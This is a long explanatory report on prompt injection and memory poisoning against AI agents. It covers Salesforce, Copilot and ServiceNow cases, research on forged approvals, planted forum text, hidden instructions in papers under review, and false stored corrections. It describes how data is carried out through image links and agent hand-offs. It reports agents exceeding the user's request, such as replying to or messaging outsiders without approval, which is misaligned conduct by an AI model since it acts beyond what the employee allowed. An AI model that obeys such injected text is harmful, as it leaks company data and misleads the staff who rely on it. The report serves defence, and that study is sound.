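ForcedLeak, the flaw that Willison described, had used the same public form. Noma Security, another security company, found and named it in 2025. As in SalesBleed, a lead contained the instructions, an employee asked the agent about the lead, and an image address carried the data out. According to Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs on 8 September, and the disclosure followed on 25 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* adds that Salesforce secured an expired domain that attackers could have exploited.

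The main fix for ForcedLeak was to enforce Trusted URLs, the safeguard that SalesBleed bypassed a year later. The fix blocked the route that the first attack used to send data out, but the agent could still mistake a lead's text for part of its task, so the researchers only had to find another route.

Microsoft 365 Copilot has had similar flaws. Itay Ravia, the head of the research group Aim Labs, called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak, a flaw his group had found in Copilot (The Hacker News, 2025). Aim Labs later became part of the network security company Cato Networks and studied Copilot again. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three more zero-click attack chains in Copilot.

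In each of the ReLeak chains, an outsider sends an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot follows them when it processes the email during an ordinary request. The employee doesn't have to open the email or approve anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's dedicated protection against injected instructions failed to stop the attacks, and describes three ways Copilot could send data out. It could put data in an image address, which Microsoft's search engine Bing then fetched. It could create a document containing such an address, which Microsoft's background services opened. It could also run a small program that got around the network restrictions on its code-execution environment. Microsoft had repaired all three by 15 November.

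Bing and the background services run on Microsoft's servers, so a company could not have blocked those two routes by restricting only its employees' browsers.

### When several agents share the work

A group of agents can have all three elements of the trifecta even if no single agent does. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, tested this in late 2025 on ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for support tickets. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes how he added a line to a ticket asking any agent that read it to email him data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read the ticket normally did a simple task, such as sorting tickets into categories, but it passed the request to other agents, including one that could read customer records and one that could send email.

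The danger came from the agents' ability to assign work to one another. The ticket-sorting agent couldn't send email and the email agent didn't read tickets, so a company that checked each agent's permissions separately might have found nothing wrong with any of them. The exchange also looked normal from the outside.

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and emailed customers a warning, but left communication between agents on by default. Costello argued that companies should have to opt in, and that only a human check would remove the problem, although it would also remove much of the automation that customers are paying for.

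The table compares the cases. In all of them, the outside text came through a channel that the company keeps open for business.

| Case | Outside text | Private data within reach | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce, 2025) | Public web form | Customer records | Image address on an expired domain |
| ServiceNow test (2025) | Support ticket | Other tickets and customer records | Email sent by another agent |
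| SalesBleed (Salesforce, 2026) | Public web form | Customer records | Image address or Slack link preview |
| ReLeak (Microsoft, 2026) | Email | Everything the employee may open, including email and documents | Bing, background services or code execution |

The data left through a tool for sending messages only in the ServiceNow test. The image and link routes relied on software around the agent that automatically opens web addresses. An administrator who looks only at the agent's list of tools would miss those routes.

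### Demonstrations and real attacks

Security researchers carried out all four of these attacks to show that they were possible. Their employers sell protection against such attacks and benefit when customers worry about them. The repairs by Salesforce and Microsoft confirm that the flaws in their products were real, but not that anyone else had used them. ForcedLeak scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity and the code-execution flaw in ReLeak scored 8.6, but the scores measure how serious an attack could be, not how often one occurs.

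Cato said it was not aware of any customers affected by ReLeak. That is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that follows an injected instruction uses its normal tools under an employee's name, so a company that keeps no log of the agent's actions might never notice the attack.

A demonstration can also be reported as a real attack. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed that outsiders could extract company data through public forms connected to Agentforce and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes the flaws as exploited in practice. But the entry is poor evidence that criminals stole anything, because an AI system generated it and its summary credits Capsule's researchers with discovering the flaws.

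Microsoft found 31 companies trying to plant promotional instructions in assistants' memories, which is better evidence of real use. These attempts relied on a user's click and were meant to win customers, not steal data, but they show that outsiders with something to gain already write text for other people's assistants.

### The argument that injection may never go away

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that injection is poorly described as a problem of finding commands hidden in data, which is how many defences treat it. In the paper's example, an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command, and whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is genuine. A defence that makes the agent ignore everything in the email will also make it ignore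 genuine approvals.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow a theory of privacy called contextual integrity from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it may be shared. They apply the same criteria to an agent's actions. In the refund example, the attacker might lie about the sender by posing as a manager, or about the conditions by inventing an approval. In either case, the payment would be appropriate if the lie were true.

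From this they derive a trade-off. Suppose an agent receives a message claiming that a manager has approved a €2,000 refund, and it cannot check the claim. In one case the approval is real, and in the other an attacker has invented it, but everything the agent can observe is identical. The agent must then pay with the same probability *p* in both cases:

P(pays the attacker) + P(refuses the genuine request) = p + (1 − p) = 1

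The forged and genuine requests contain no difference that a model could detect, so an agent that pays 70% of the time pays 70% of the forged requests and refuses 30% of the genuine ones. If it never pays, it stops every forgery but also blocks every genuine request. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, however capable the model is.

The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but the argument depends on how often an agent faces two cases that look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove such pairs exist in every system, and that a trustworthy check would let the agent tell the two cases apart. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents take on longer tasks with less supervision, because attackers can keep inventing new circumstances while each check covers only some of them.

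### What the experiments add

To test existing defences, the researchers built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds of email apart, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

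The test design partly explains this result. The researchers had deliberately removed the words that such detectors search for, and the detectors were given only the email, not the employee's instructions. Nobody could reliably identify a false claim of permission from the email alone. The result still confirms that a company cannot depend on a filter that examines incoming text in isolation. In the tests of CorruptRAG, another detector likewise missed most of the planted passages that contained no command.

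When the employee had asked only for a summary of the same emails, Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B should have sent nothing, but it replied to 54.0% of those that claimed permission and 49.8% of the others. The false claim added only about four percentage points, so the model's main failure was exceeding the employee's request. SecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training to resist injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. The researchers suggest that its training may have prepared it only for cruder attacks.

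In their most striking experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, write emails meant to make an email assistant running on the same model send a reply without the employee's permission. After each failed attempt, another model explained what had gone wrong, and the attacker revised the email. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the employee, which the assistant mistook for a real instruction.

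The conditions favoured the attacker, which had the assistant's standing instructions and up to 45 attempts per scenario. A single unauthorised reply counted as success. The instructions also told the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user first, which removed the safeguard of user confirmation. But the extra attempts don't explain most of the result, because the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked on models they had not been written for, in 63.3% of cases on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

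The gap between 0.67% and 96.7% shows that injection tests can mislead. A developer who tests a model against a fixed list of known attacks may report a failure rate below 1%, even though the same model fails almost every time against an attacker who adapts their attacks. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this experiment and may do better, but only tests with an adaptive attacker could show that.

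Clear instructions helped considerably in another test, which involved no attacker. A colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task, such as updating a tracker, and to send an outside contact a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the employee told the agent that external communication needed the employee's approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Such an instruction is easy to give, but it addresses overeager agents, and the test does not show that it would stop an attacker who forges the approval.

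### Limiting the agent instead of improving its judgement

A company can use an agent that misses some injections if those misses can do little harm. Once outside text has entered the prompt, the surrounding software can withdraw the tools for payments and external messages, restrict record queries to the customer who wrote the ticket, and remove links and images from the answer. The software enforces these limits whatever the model outputs, so an injection that controls the model's output still cannot trigger a refund. Information-flow designs extend this approach by tracking which data came from untrusted sources.

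Under this reply, the theorem still holds, but one of the two errors does less harm. An agent that reviews new leads doesn't need to post in Slack or display images from unknown websites. Removing those abilities would have blocked the routes used in SalesBleed and barely affected the sales team's work.

Strict isolation is more limiting when the agent's job is to act on what outsiders write. An agent that may never pay a refund after reading a ticket cannot handle refunds, which is Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's objection to strict isolation. Often the company can check the ticket's claim elsewhere. If refunds above €200 need a manager's signature, the software can look for the signature in the finance system and ignore what the ticket says about it. This distinguishes a genuine request from a forged one, provided that the attacker cannot write to the finance system. When a claim has no independent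 record, such as a customer's account of a damaged parcel, the agent must still choose between trusting too much and too little.

For those cases, a company can require an employee to confirm the action. The request for confirmation has to appear before the agent acts and show what it is about to do. In SalesBleed, the notice about blocked content could appear after the data had left. Antipov mentions a similar problem in the coding tool Kiro, where data could leave before the user pressed the button to allow it. Employees who are asked to confirm actions often may also approve them without reading the requests.

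The theorem and the experiments make it unlikely that better training or filtering alone will solve injection for agents that must act on claims they cannot check. Limits on tools and data can make a particular system reasonably safe, as long as they also cover the previews, images and background services around the agent. However, these limits do not protect the content of the agent's answers. An agent that is only allowed to read and summarise can give an employee a summary that an outsider has distorted, and the employee may then issue a refund that the agent had no power to issue itself.

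## Can a few submissions distort an analysis of many?

Companies also use language models to group support tickets, summarise reviews, rank complaints and score applications. In each case the output is a judgement about text that outsiders wrote, and one outsider can distort it if their text counts for more than it should.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a program that summarises product reviews from an online shop. It has no tools and cannot buy anything, but an instruction in a single review could lead it to promote one product or discredit others.

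### How one text gains extra weight

Such an analysis typically extracts the relevant statements from each text, groups similar ones, counts the statements in each group and writes a summary. Ideally every customer would have equal weight, but most of these steps can give one customer's text extra weight.

A clear, quotable demand is more likely to be extracted. *A Hybrid Supervised-LLM Pipeline for Actionable Suggestion Mining in Unstructured Customer Reviews* (Trivedi, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps only reviews with a concrete suggestion for the business, which made up 13% to 18% of the data. A language model then rewrites each suggestion as a short statement. The system keeps a review that asks for more outdoor seating but may drop a long, vague complaint about crowding.

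Repeating a suggestion helps an attacker at the grouping step. Trivedi and colleagues give grouped suggestions priority over single ones because they assume that several customers raised them. They describe no check of who submitted the reviews, so one person could create a group by making the same suggestion three times. The rewriting might also remove similarities in style that would have revealed a single author.

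In some systems, one text can create a new topic. *RAILS* (Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski, 2026) describes how the helpdesk company Zendesk sorts support tickets every week. For each ticket, a language model picks an existing topic label, creates a new one or marks the ticket as noise. A single ticket is enough to create a label, whereas Zendesk's earlier method needed at least five similar tickets to form a group. The new method also never retires a label. The topics feed into help articles and AI assistants, so a false topic could spread beyond the analysis.

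The earlier method's five-ticket minimum left 34% to 40% of tickets ungrouped for three of the four companies in the comparison. The new method also merges about 78% of new labels into existing ones, which limits how many stray topics remain. Oliya and colleagues report no test with hostile tickets.

When the model writes the summary, it may repeat one commenter's claim to speak for "everyone in our industry" as though many customers had written in. An instruction to the model inside a comment can interfere with any step where the model reads it.

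Without such an advantage, a small group's views are more likely to be left out of the analysis. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 300 opinions per topic and found that every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest.

### One comment, many research reports

A comment can also get extra weight from the page it appears on. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech (a different group from the one behind CorruptRAG) studied deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with sources. A company might use one to compare suppliers or software. The researchers asked three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants and cancelling a subscription.

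Pages that users can write or edit, mostly on Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of the web addresses these systems retrieved. On at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one user-written page for more than one question, and STORM retrieved one page for 16 questions. An attacker can therefore add a comment to a page the systems already retrieve, without knowing how anyone will phrase a question.

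To test this without posting anything online, the researchers intercepted the search results and added text that recommended an invented product or service. They measured how often the altered page reached the agent (exposure), how often the report listed that page as a source (citation) and how often the report named the invented product (mention). A report can cite the page without naming the product. The invented product never appeared without exposure, so the overall mention rate equals the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate after exposure.

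For Co-STORM, this gives 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or a mention in about 31% of all reports. The table's first three columns of figures cover all reports, and the last covers only reports where the agent received the altered text.

| Test and system | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short snippet, one page: STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Short snippet, one page: Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
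| Short snippet, one page: OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Full text, three pages: STORM | 75.6% | 41.7% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| Full text, three pages: Co-STORM | 35.7% | 35.7% | 18.8% | 52.5% |
| Full text, three pages: OmniThink | 61.7% | 46.7% | 18.3% | 29.7% |

In the snippet test, the agents saw only the short extract that a search engine shows under each result, with about 13 words added. The mention rate was 38–51% after exposure and 22–37% over all reports. The paper's abstract presents the higher range as a citation rate over all reports. The test assumes that the search engine includes the attacker's words in its extract, which a real attacker cannot control.

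The full-text test avoids that assumption. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of whole Reddit threads, an unfavourable position for the attacker. The added text made up about 12% of a typical thread but at most 4% of all the text the agent retrieved for a question. When the agent had retrieved the added text, 30% to 53% of its reports still named the product. That was 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in snippet attacks that also altered three pages, so the extra text weakened the attack but did not stop it.

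The results varied widely by subject. When STORM received the altered text, all of its reports named an invented roadside assistance service, but none named an invented cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, no system retrieved an altered page, because few user-written pages recurred.

After a draft of the study became public, moderators of supplement forums on Reddit reported that people were already attempting such manipulation, but their reports don't show how often it succeeds. The researchers then gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from these forums, mostly about substances with little evidence behind them. The altered text reached the agent in 99 cases, and in 46 of these (46%, or 10% of all questions) Co-STORM's report named a compound that doesn't exist.

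Excluding user-written sites prevents this attack on those sites, and the measured loss was small. When the researchers blocked eight such sites for Co-STORM, the average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5 and the number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. However, a language model gave the scores, and the researchers warn that they mostly reflect how well the report is written. The scores would hardly change if the report lost first-hand experience, such as a customer's account of how a supplier handles late deliveries.

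All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an older model. The researchers did not attack commercial products, but they did count the sources those products cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research, so exposure probably differs a great deal between products.

### Hidden instructions in papers under review

When a model scores applications, an attacker has a different advantage, because the applicant writes most of what the model reads. The best evidence comes from scientific peer review, where some authors have hidden instructions in their papers in case a reviewer gives them to a language model.

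*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5-mini's reviews of 1,441 papers from two machine-learning conferences with and without hidden instructions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 papers. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models with simple instructions, then newer ones with text written by a model trained to raise scores. Average scores in the table are out of 10.

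| Study and model | Papers | Measure | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, general request for praise | 1,441 | Average score | 6.86 | 7.21 |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, request for a perfect score | 1,441 | Share of papers scored 10 | 0% | 30% |
| Keuper, GPT-5-mini | 1,000 | Share of papers rated acceptable | 54% | 100% |
| Xin and colleagues, five older models | 100 | Average score | 5.72 | 7.33 |
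| Xin and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 300 | Average score | 5.24 | 7.41 |
| Xin and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 300 | Average score | 5.56 | 6.17 |

The same model, GPT-5-mini, appears almost unaffected in one row and completely compromised in another. The measures explain part of the gap. Keuper counted every score of 6 or more as acceptable, so a rise of only one point, from 5 to 6, was enough to make a paper acceptable. The instructions also differed. Zhu and colleagues told the model to be critical and gave it a reference paper for each score, which may have made its scores more stable.

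Keuper also placed the injected sentence before the text of the paper, where a reviewer's own request would normally go. An instruction there looks like a legitimate request, so the 100% is probably too high for an instruction inside a document. Still, the average shift of 0.35 points understates the risk. An applicant cares about one score, and a direct request for a perfect 10 succeeded in 30% of cases, even though the model never gave a 10 otherwise.

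Repeating the general instruction within one text hardly changed the average score, which stayed between 7.25 and 7.29 with three, five, seven or nine copies. Repetition across several submissions is different because it can create a group and raise a count.

Injected instructions still work on newer models, but much less on some than on others. The request for a perfect score worked in nearly 57% of cases on the older GPT-4o-mini and in 30% on GPT-5-mini. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, the average score from GPT-5.4 rose by only 0.61 points, compared with 2.17 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but the share of rejected papers that GPT-5.4 rated acceptable still rose from 33% to 52%. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) also found that GPT-5.4 was comparatively resistant and that injected instructions softened the criticism in reviews by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these studies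 tested models released since.

Apparent resistance can also be a sign of a weak model. Three models in Keuper's test barely reacted to the instruction, but 56% to 70% of their reviews contained scores that the conference's scale doesn't allow. These models may have failed to follow the attacker's instruction because they followed instructions poorly in general.

Asking the same model several times offers little protection. Xin and colleagues used a system that writes four reviews of each paper. In a subset of 140 attacked papers, the typical spread between the four scores fell from 0.88 points to 0.09. The four reviews nearly always agreed on the inflated score, so averaging them would not have corrected it.

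A company can remove invisible instructions by reading submitted documents as images. In Keuper's tests, tools that extracted text from a PDF passed hidden text to the model, while tools that worked from an image of the page did not. This doesn't help against instructions or false claims in visible text.

### Three comments out of 300

Suppose a company asks customers about its refund process and receives 300 comments. Someone who wants the company to raise its €200 limit wrote three of them, each claiming that business customers are leaving because of the limit. All the figures and summaries in this example are invented.

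| Theme | 297 genuine comments | All 300 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds take too long | 120 (40.4%) | 120 (40.0%) |
| The form is confusing | 60 (20.2%) | 60 (20.0%) |
| Other remarks | 117 (39.4%) | 117 (39.0%) |
| The €200 limit drives customers away | 0 | 3 (1.0%) |

The count barely changes, but a model that summarises the comments directly might replace "Customers mainly complain about slow refunds" with "The company is losing business customers over its €200 limit, and refunds are also slow." The new claim is more alarming, and a manager would probably act on it first. A check that every sentence has a source would not catch this, because three comments support the new claim.

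Filtering can increase the planted comments' share before anyone writes a summary. If the software keeps only comments that contain a concrete suggestion, and 45 of the genuine ones do, the three planted comments make up 3 of 48, or about 6%. If the genuine suggestions cover many subjects, three similar planted ones could form one of the largest groups.

The obvious remedy is to count the opinions before summarising them. *REFER* (2025), a method for reducing bias in opinion summaries, has a model work out how common each opinion is, compare the draft summary with those frequencies and revise it. A company can also require the summary to say how many comments support each theme, since "three of 300 comments mention the limit" is much less alarming than "customers are leaving".

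If the model reads all 300 comments in one prompt and reports the totals, an instruction in one comment can change those totals. It is safer to have the model label each comment in a separate prompt and let ordinary software add up the labels, because an instruction can then change only the label of the comment that contains it. Zendesk's system labels 15 tickets per prompt, which is cheaper, but an instruction in one ticket could in principle change the labels of the other 14.

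### What counting by submitter can fix

If each comment is labeled separately and gets one vote, *m* planted comments among *n* can change any theme's share by at most *m*/*n*. For 3 comments among 300, that is one percentage point. Counting submitters instead of comments lowers the limit when one person has written several. Three planted comments from one customer account would count as one vote among 298, or 0.3%. A comment that claims to speak for a whole industry would also count as one vote.

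By the same formula, the method fails when there are few submissions. Three planted comments among 12 can move a share by 25 percentage points, so a new product with few reviews is an easy target. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026), a simulation of rating systems, similarly found that a few false reviews did the most damage to items with no earlier honest reviews and had less effect as honest reviews accumulated. Counting by submitter also relies on each account belonging to a different person, so fake accounts undermine it.

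It offers no protection when the model judges a single text, such as an application or a research paper. It also doesn't help a research agent that treats a whole forum thread as one source, unless the software can separate the thread's authors and count them individually.

A count also measures how common a complaint is, not how serious it is. If 1 comment of 300 reports that the refund form displays other people's bank details, it would rank below the confusing layout, but the company should still test the form. It can respond to an alarming claim about the €200 limit in the same way, by checking whether business customers have left.

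## How can false corrections and saved memories mislead later users?

A false correction can last much longer than a false comment, which distorts the summary it appears in. An assistant that learns from its users may store the correction and repeat it to every colleague who later asks the same question. Those colleagues usually can't tell who taught the assistant the answer.

### Learning without retraining

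These assistants learn by saving text, which the retriever searches along with the other documents, and the language model stays unchanged. When a user submits a correction, the software may store it as a new question-and-answer pair, edit an existing entry or delete an entry that led to the wrong answer. It may also save a memory that the assistant reads in later sessions.

*MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system from Huawei, can add, edit and delete records when a user corrects them. It also searches recent conversations for corrections that users made in passing, for example by rejecting a recommendation. A language model then judges how long each correction should apply. For example, "Refund this customer in full" concerns a single task, while a new refund limit should last. If the model mistakes a one-off decision for a lasting rule, the system can mislead later users even when nobody has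 attacked it.

### Vigil learns from support conversations

*Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes Vigil, a support agent on ByteDance's cloud platform. Vigil joins a chat after a human support analyst has taken over from the first-line chatbot, and it answers the customer's simpler questions while the analyst works on the rest. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it processed 131,433 support cases, collected 272,325 knowledge entries on its own and sent 136,234 answers.

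If Vigil can't answer a question, it waits for the analyst's answer, extracts it and stores it as a question-and-answer pair. If Vigil does answer and an analyst or customer clicks "Accept", it can store its own answer as a pair too. Vigil also extracts content from documents that people link to in the chat. Liu and colleagues treat these documents as authoritative and describe no check on who posted the link.

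Vigil checks entries mostly after storing them. When nobody accepts one of its answers, a language model compares that answer with the rest of the conversation. The model keeps the entries the answer was based on if the analyst agreed or nobody returned to the subject, edits them if the analyst's answer differed slightly, and deletes them if Vigil's answer was completely wrong.

In one case, Vigil had stored an entry that attributed an upload error to the way a file name was encoded. It suggested the fix for that encoding problem to a second customer, who didn't accept it because a known software bug had caused the error this time. The review then added the missing conditions to the entry.

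Learning made Vigil much more accurate in a test on 300 support cases with the model that ByteDance uses in practice. The full system's answers were correct 59.1% of the time, compared with 40.9% without the review and 15.4% without any learning. But about four in ten answers were still wrong, and the review treats an answer as correct when the conversation moves on, so a customer who gives up would have the same effect as a satisfied one. Liu and colleagues chose this rule because relying on clicks alone would discard many good answers that users never accepted. They report no test in which anyone deliberately fed Vigil false information.

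### SAP asks the contributor first

The software company SAP takes more precautions with a memory that its coding assistants share. According to *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026), when an assistant adds a lesson to a project's notes, a script detects the change and asks the developer for permission to share the lesson. If the developer agrees, language models rewrite the lesson as questions and answers, scan it for security problems and compare it with existing memories. By 22 July 2026, selected teams had contributed 900 lessons, and 483 of those lessons had produced 1,144 memories.

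The security scan looks for passwords, personal data, unsafe code and dangerous software packages. It accepted nothing unsafe in three runs of 56 cases, but its developers had invented the cases themselves. A false statement about a refund limit would contain none of the things the scan looks for. Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that an incorrect memory may pass if it doesn't look suspicious, and that other agents may receive it until enough users vote it down.

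| | Vigil | SAP's shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stored without anyone's approval | Analysts' answers and content from linked documents | Nothing; the contributor approves each transfer |
| Effect of a user's click | "Accept" can store Vigil's answer | A vote changes the memory's trust score |
| Checks before storage | Whether the analyst gave a definite answer | Missing context, security problems, overlap with existing memories |
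| Checks after storage | Comparison with later support conversations | Votes, with a limit for each user |

Neither system requires the person responsible for a fact to confirm it before storing it. SAP's contributors approve the sharing of their own notes, so a mistaken or dishonest contributor will approve a false note.

### A false correction about refunds

Suppose the refund assistant stores corrections in a similar way, and an attacker has taken over an employee's account. The attacker asks for the largest refund allowed without a manager's signature, and the assistant correctly answers €200. The attacker then writes in the correction box that the limit has been €2,000 since the spring.

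A language model turns this into the original question paired with the answer "€2,000, since the spring". The security scan finds no password or dangerous command. The software compares the pair with the policy page and finds a conflict, but stores the pair anyway because corrections are supposed to conflict with the old answer.

The next day a colleague asks the same question in slightly different words. The retriever ranks the new pair first because its question closely resembles hers. The assistant gives the limit as €2,000, and she approves a refund of €1,500. If she then clicks "Accept", she too endorses the false entry.

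In the PoisonedRAG attack, each planted passage needed one part that resembled the question and another that stated the false answer. Here the attacker supplies only the false answer, and the software adds the matching question.

The stored pair may also look more authoritative than the policy page. It is newer, answers the exact question and explains why the older document differs, much like the passages in the CorruptRAG attack. The policy page may be long and several years old, with the limit in the middle of a paragraph. If the prompt introduces stored pairs as "verified answers" or "corrections from colleagues", the model may favor them even more.

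### Deleting a correct entry

An attacker can cause similar damage by getting the system to remove correct information. Suppose an assistant with rules like Vigil's has stored an answer with the correct limit. If someone with an analyst's account contradicts it in a support chat, the review may judge the stored answer wrong and delete it. The next time a customer asks, the assistant may find no suitable entry, wait for an analyst and store whatever that analyst writes.

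Deleting honest passages makes any remaining false passage more effective, because less text contradicts it. Deletion is also harder to notice than added false text, since a filter that looks for suspicious text has nothing to examine. After a deletion, an old but genuine ticket about a €150 refund could become the best match for the question and produce a wrong answer.

*MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on how agents form memories, includes a category called selection poisoning, for attacks on what the memory retains. It also tests memories that have lost the context in which they were valid. With such a memory, a DeepSeek model kept its normal behaviour on 99.4% of queries within the original context but on only 26.7% of those outside it. In the refund example, a genuine €2,000 exception for one large customer could become the limit for everyone if the stored pair left out the customer's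 name.

### Answers stored without their source

A false entry is particularly hard to correct if the software keeps the conclusion but not the evidence for it. Kwon (2026) tested this in *Reclaim Evaluation* with tasks such as adding up a shopping bill. The model first committed to a wrong total. Kwon then gave it a short note from its memory and told it where the error was, but not the correct answer.

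If the note contained only the wrong total, the model had no prices to calculate the right one from, and stronger models did no better than weaker ones. Four of the eight models confidently repeated that total, although they declined to answer when the memory was empty. When the software required models to fill in a field, those that normally declined gave the wrong total in 72% to 100% of cases. When a language model wrote the notes and was told to keep the prices and drop the total, the tested models recovered the correct answer in 49% to 88% of cases.

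A stored pair that contains only "€2,000" has the same weakness. If a colleague later objects that the limit seems too high, the assistant can check it only by retrieving the policy page. If the stored entry linked to that page, the assistant would have a source to check.

Kwon found that keeping the original figures also protected models against a correction that confidently gave a wrong value. Whether they withstood repeated pressure or an invented source depended on their capability. A company therefore can't assume that a small model that resists a single false claim will also resist a persistent user.

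### The same claim as a remark and as a memory

Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured how much more credible a claim becomes once it is saved. Three AI agents debated multiple-choice questions and voted on the answers. After each correct answer, the system saved the whole discussion. With each new question, it showed the agents the three most similar saved discussions.

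One malicious agent could not write to the memory directly, but it knew a future question and had a wrong answer to promote. In up to three earlier discussions, it helped the team reach the correct answer and added a false note about the future question. Because the team had answered correctly, the system saved the note as part of a successful discussion.

The table shows how often this replaced a correct answer with the attacker's. MMLU-Pro tests reasoning, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions and MedMCQA contains medical exam questions. G-Memory is a more selective memory system.

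| Memory and form of the attack | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: direct claim, no planted note | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Basic: planted note, attacker absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Basic: planted note, attacker points to it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| G-Memory: direct claim, no planted note | 2.5% | 25.3% | 10.5% |
| G-Memory: planted note, attacker absent | 9.9% | 13.9% | 18.4% |
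| G-Memory: planted note, attacker points to it | 22.2% | 34.2% | 39.5% |

With the basic memory, the planted note misled the team more often than the attacker's direct claim, even when the attacker was absent. On one medical question, an agent recognised evidence for the correct drug but followed the note because it came from a successful discussion. An "Accept" click can give false statements credibility in the same way, because a customer may accept an answer that solved the problem without checking every statement in it.

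Storing a claim in memory doesn't always make it more effective. With G-Memory, a direct claim worked better on TruthfulQA than a planted note that nobody pointed out. The experiment also favoured the attacker, because the attacker knew the future question and the memory covered only ten earlier tasks. A company's store is much larger, so a planted note would compete with more entries.

When the attacker relies on the system to store the text, the formula for a planted passage gains another factor:

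P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(wrong answer | retrieved)

For MMLU-Pro with the basic memory, the system stored the note in 98.8% of cases, retrieved it in 86.6% of those and gave the attacker's answer in 38.0% of the cases with retrieval. All three steps therefore happened in 32.5% of cases (0.988 × 0.866 × 0.380). On the other two question sets, the system gave the attacker's answer in more than 80% of the cases with retrieval, probably because the agents could not work out the answer themselves. A model can't work out a company's refund limit either and must look it up.

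Ahn and Chang added an auditing agent that read the discussions afterwards. If an attack counted as successful only when the auditor missed it, the success rate with the basic memory fell from 32.5% to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro but only from 79.1% to 67.2% on MedMCQA. The auditor did best where the false note visibly contradicted the agents' reasoning.

### A document that plants a memory

Earlier attacks required more access. AgentPoison, which Zhaorun Chen and others published in 2024, placed malicious examples directly in an agent's long-term memory or knowledge base. MINJA, which Shen Dong and others published in 2025, did not need that direct access, but the attacker still had to talk to the agent.

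Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, assume the attacker can only change a document, web page or email that the user gives to the assistant. The attacker cannot see the assistant's memory or take part in later conversations. The changed text leads the assistant to save a false statement about the user, such as that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants files uploaded to a certain address. The researchers call this sleeper memory poisoning because the saved statement has no effect until a later request makes it relevant.

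They tested 700 combinations of documents and false memories, 200 of which were meant to influence an agent's actions. The table shows the results for those actions. The storage figures come from tests in which the assistant managed its own memory, and the retrieval figures from tests in which a separate model selected the relevant memories. The last two columns cover later requests on a related subject.

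| Model | False memory stored | Retrieved once stored | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
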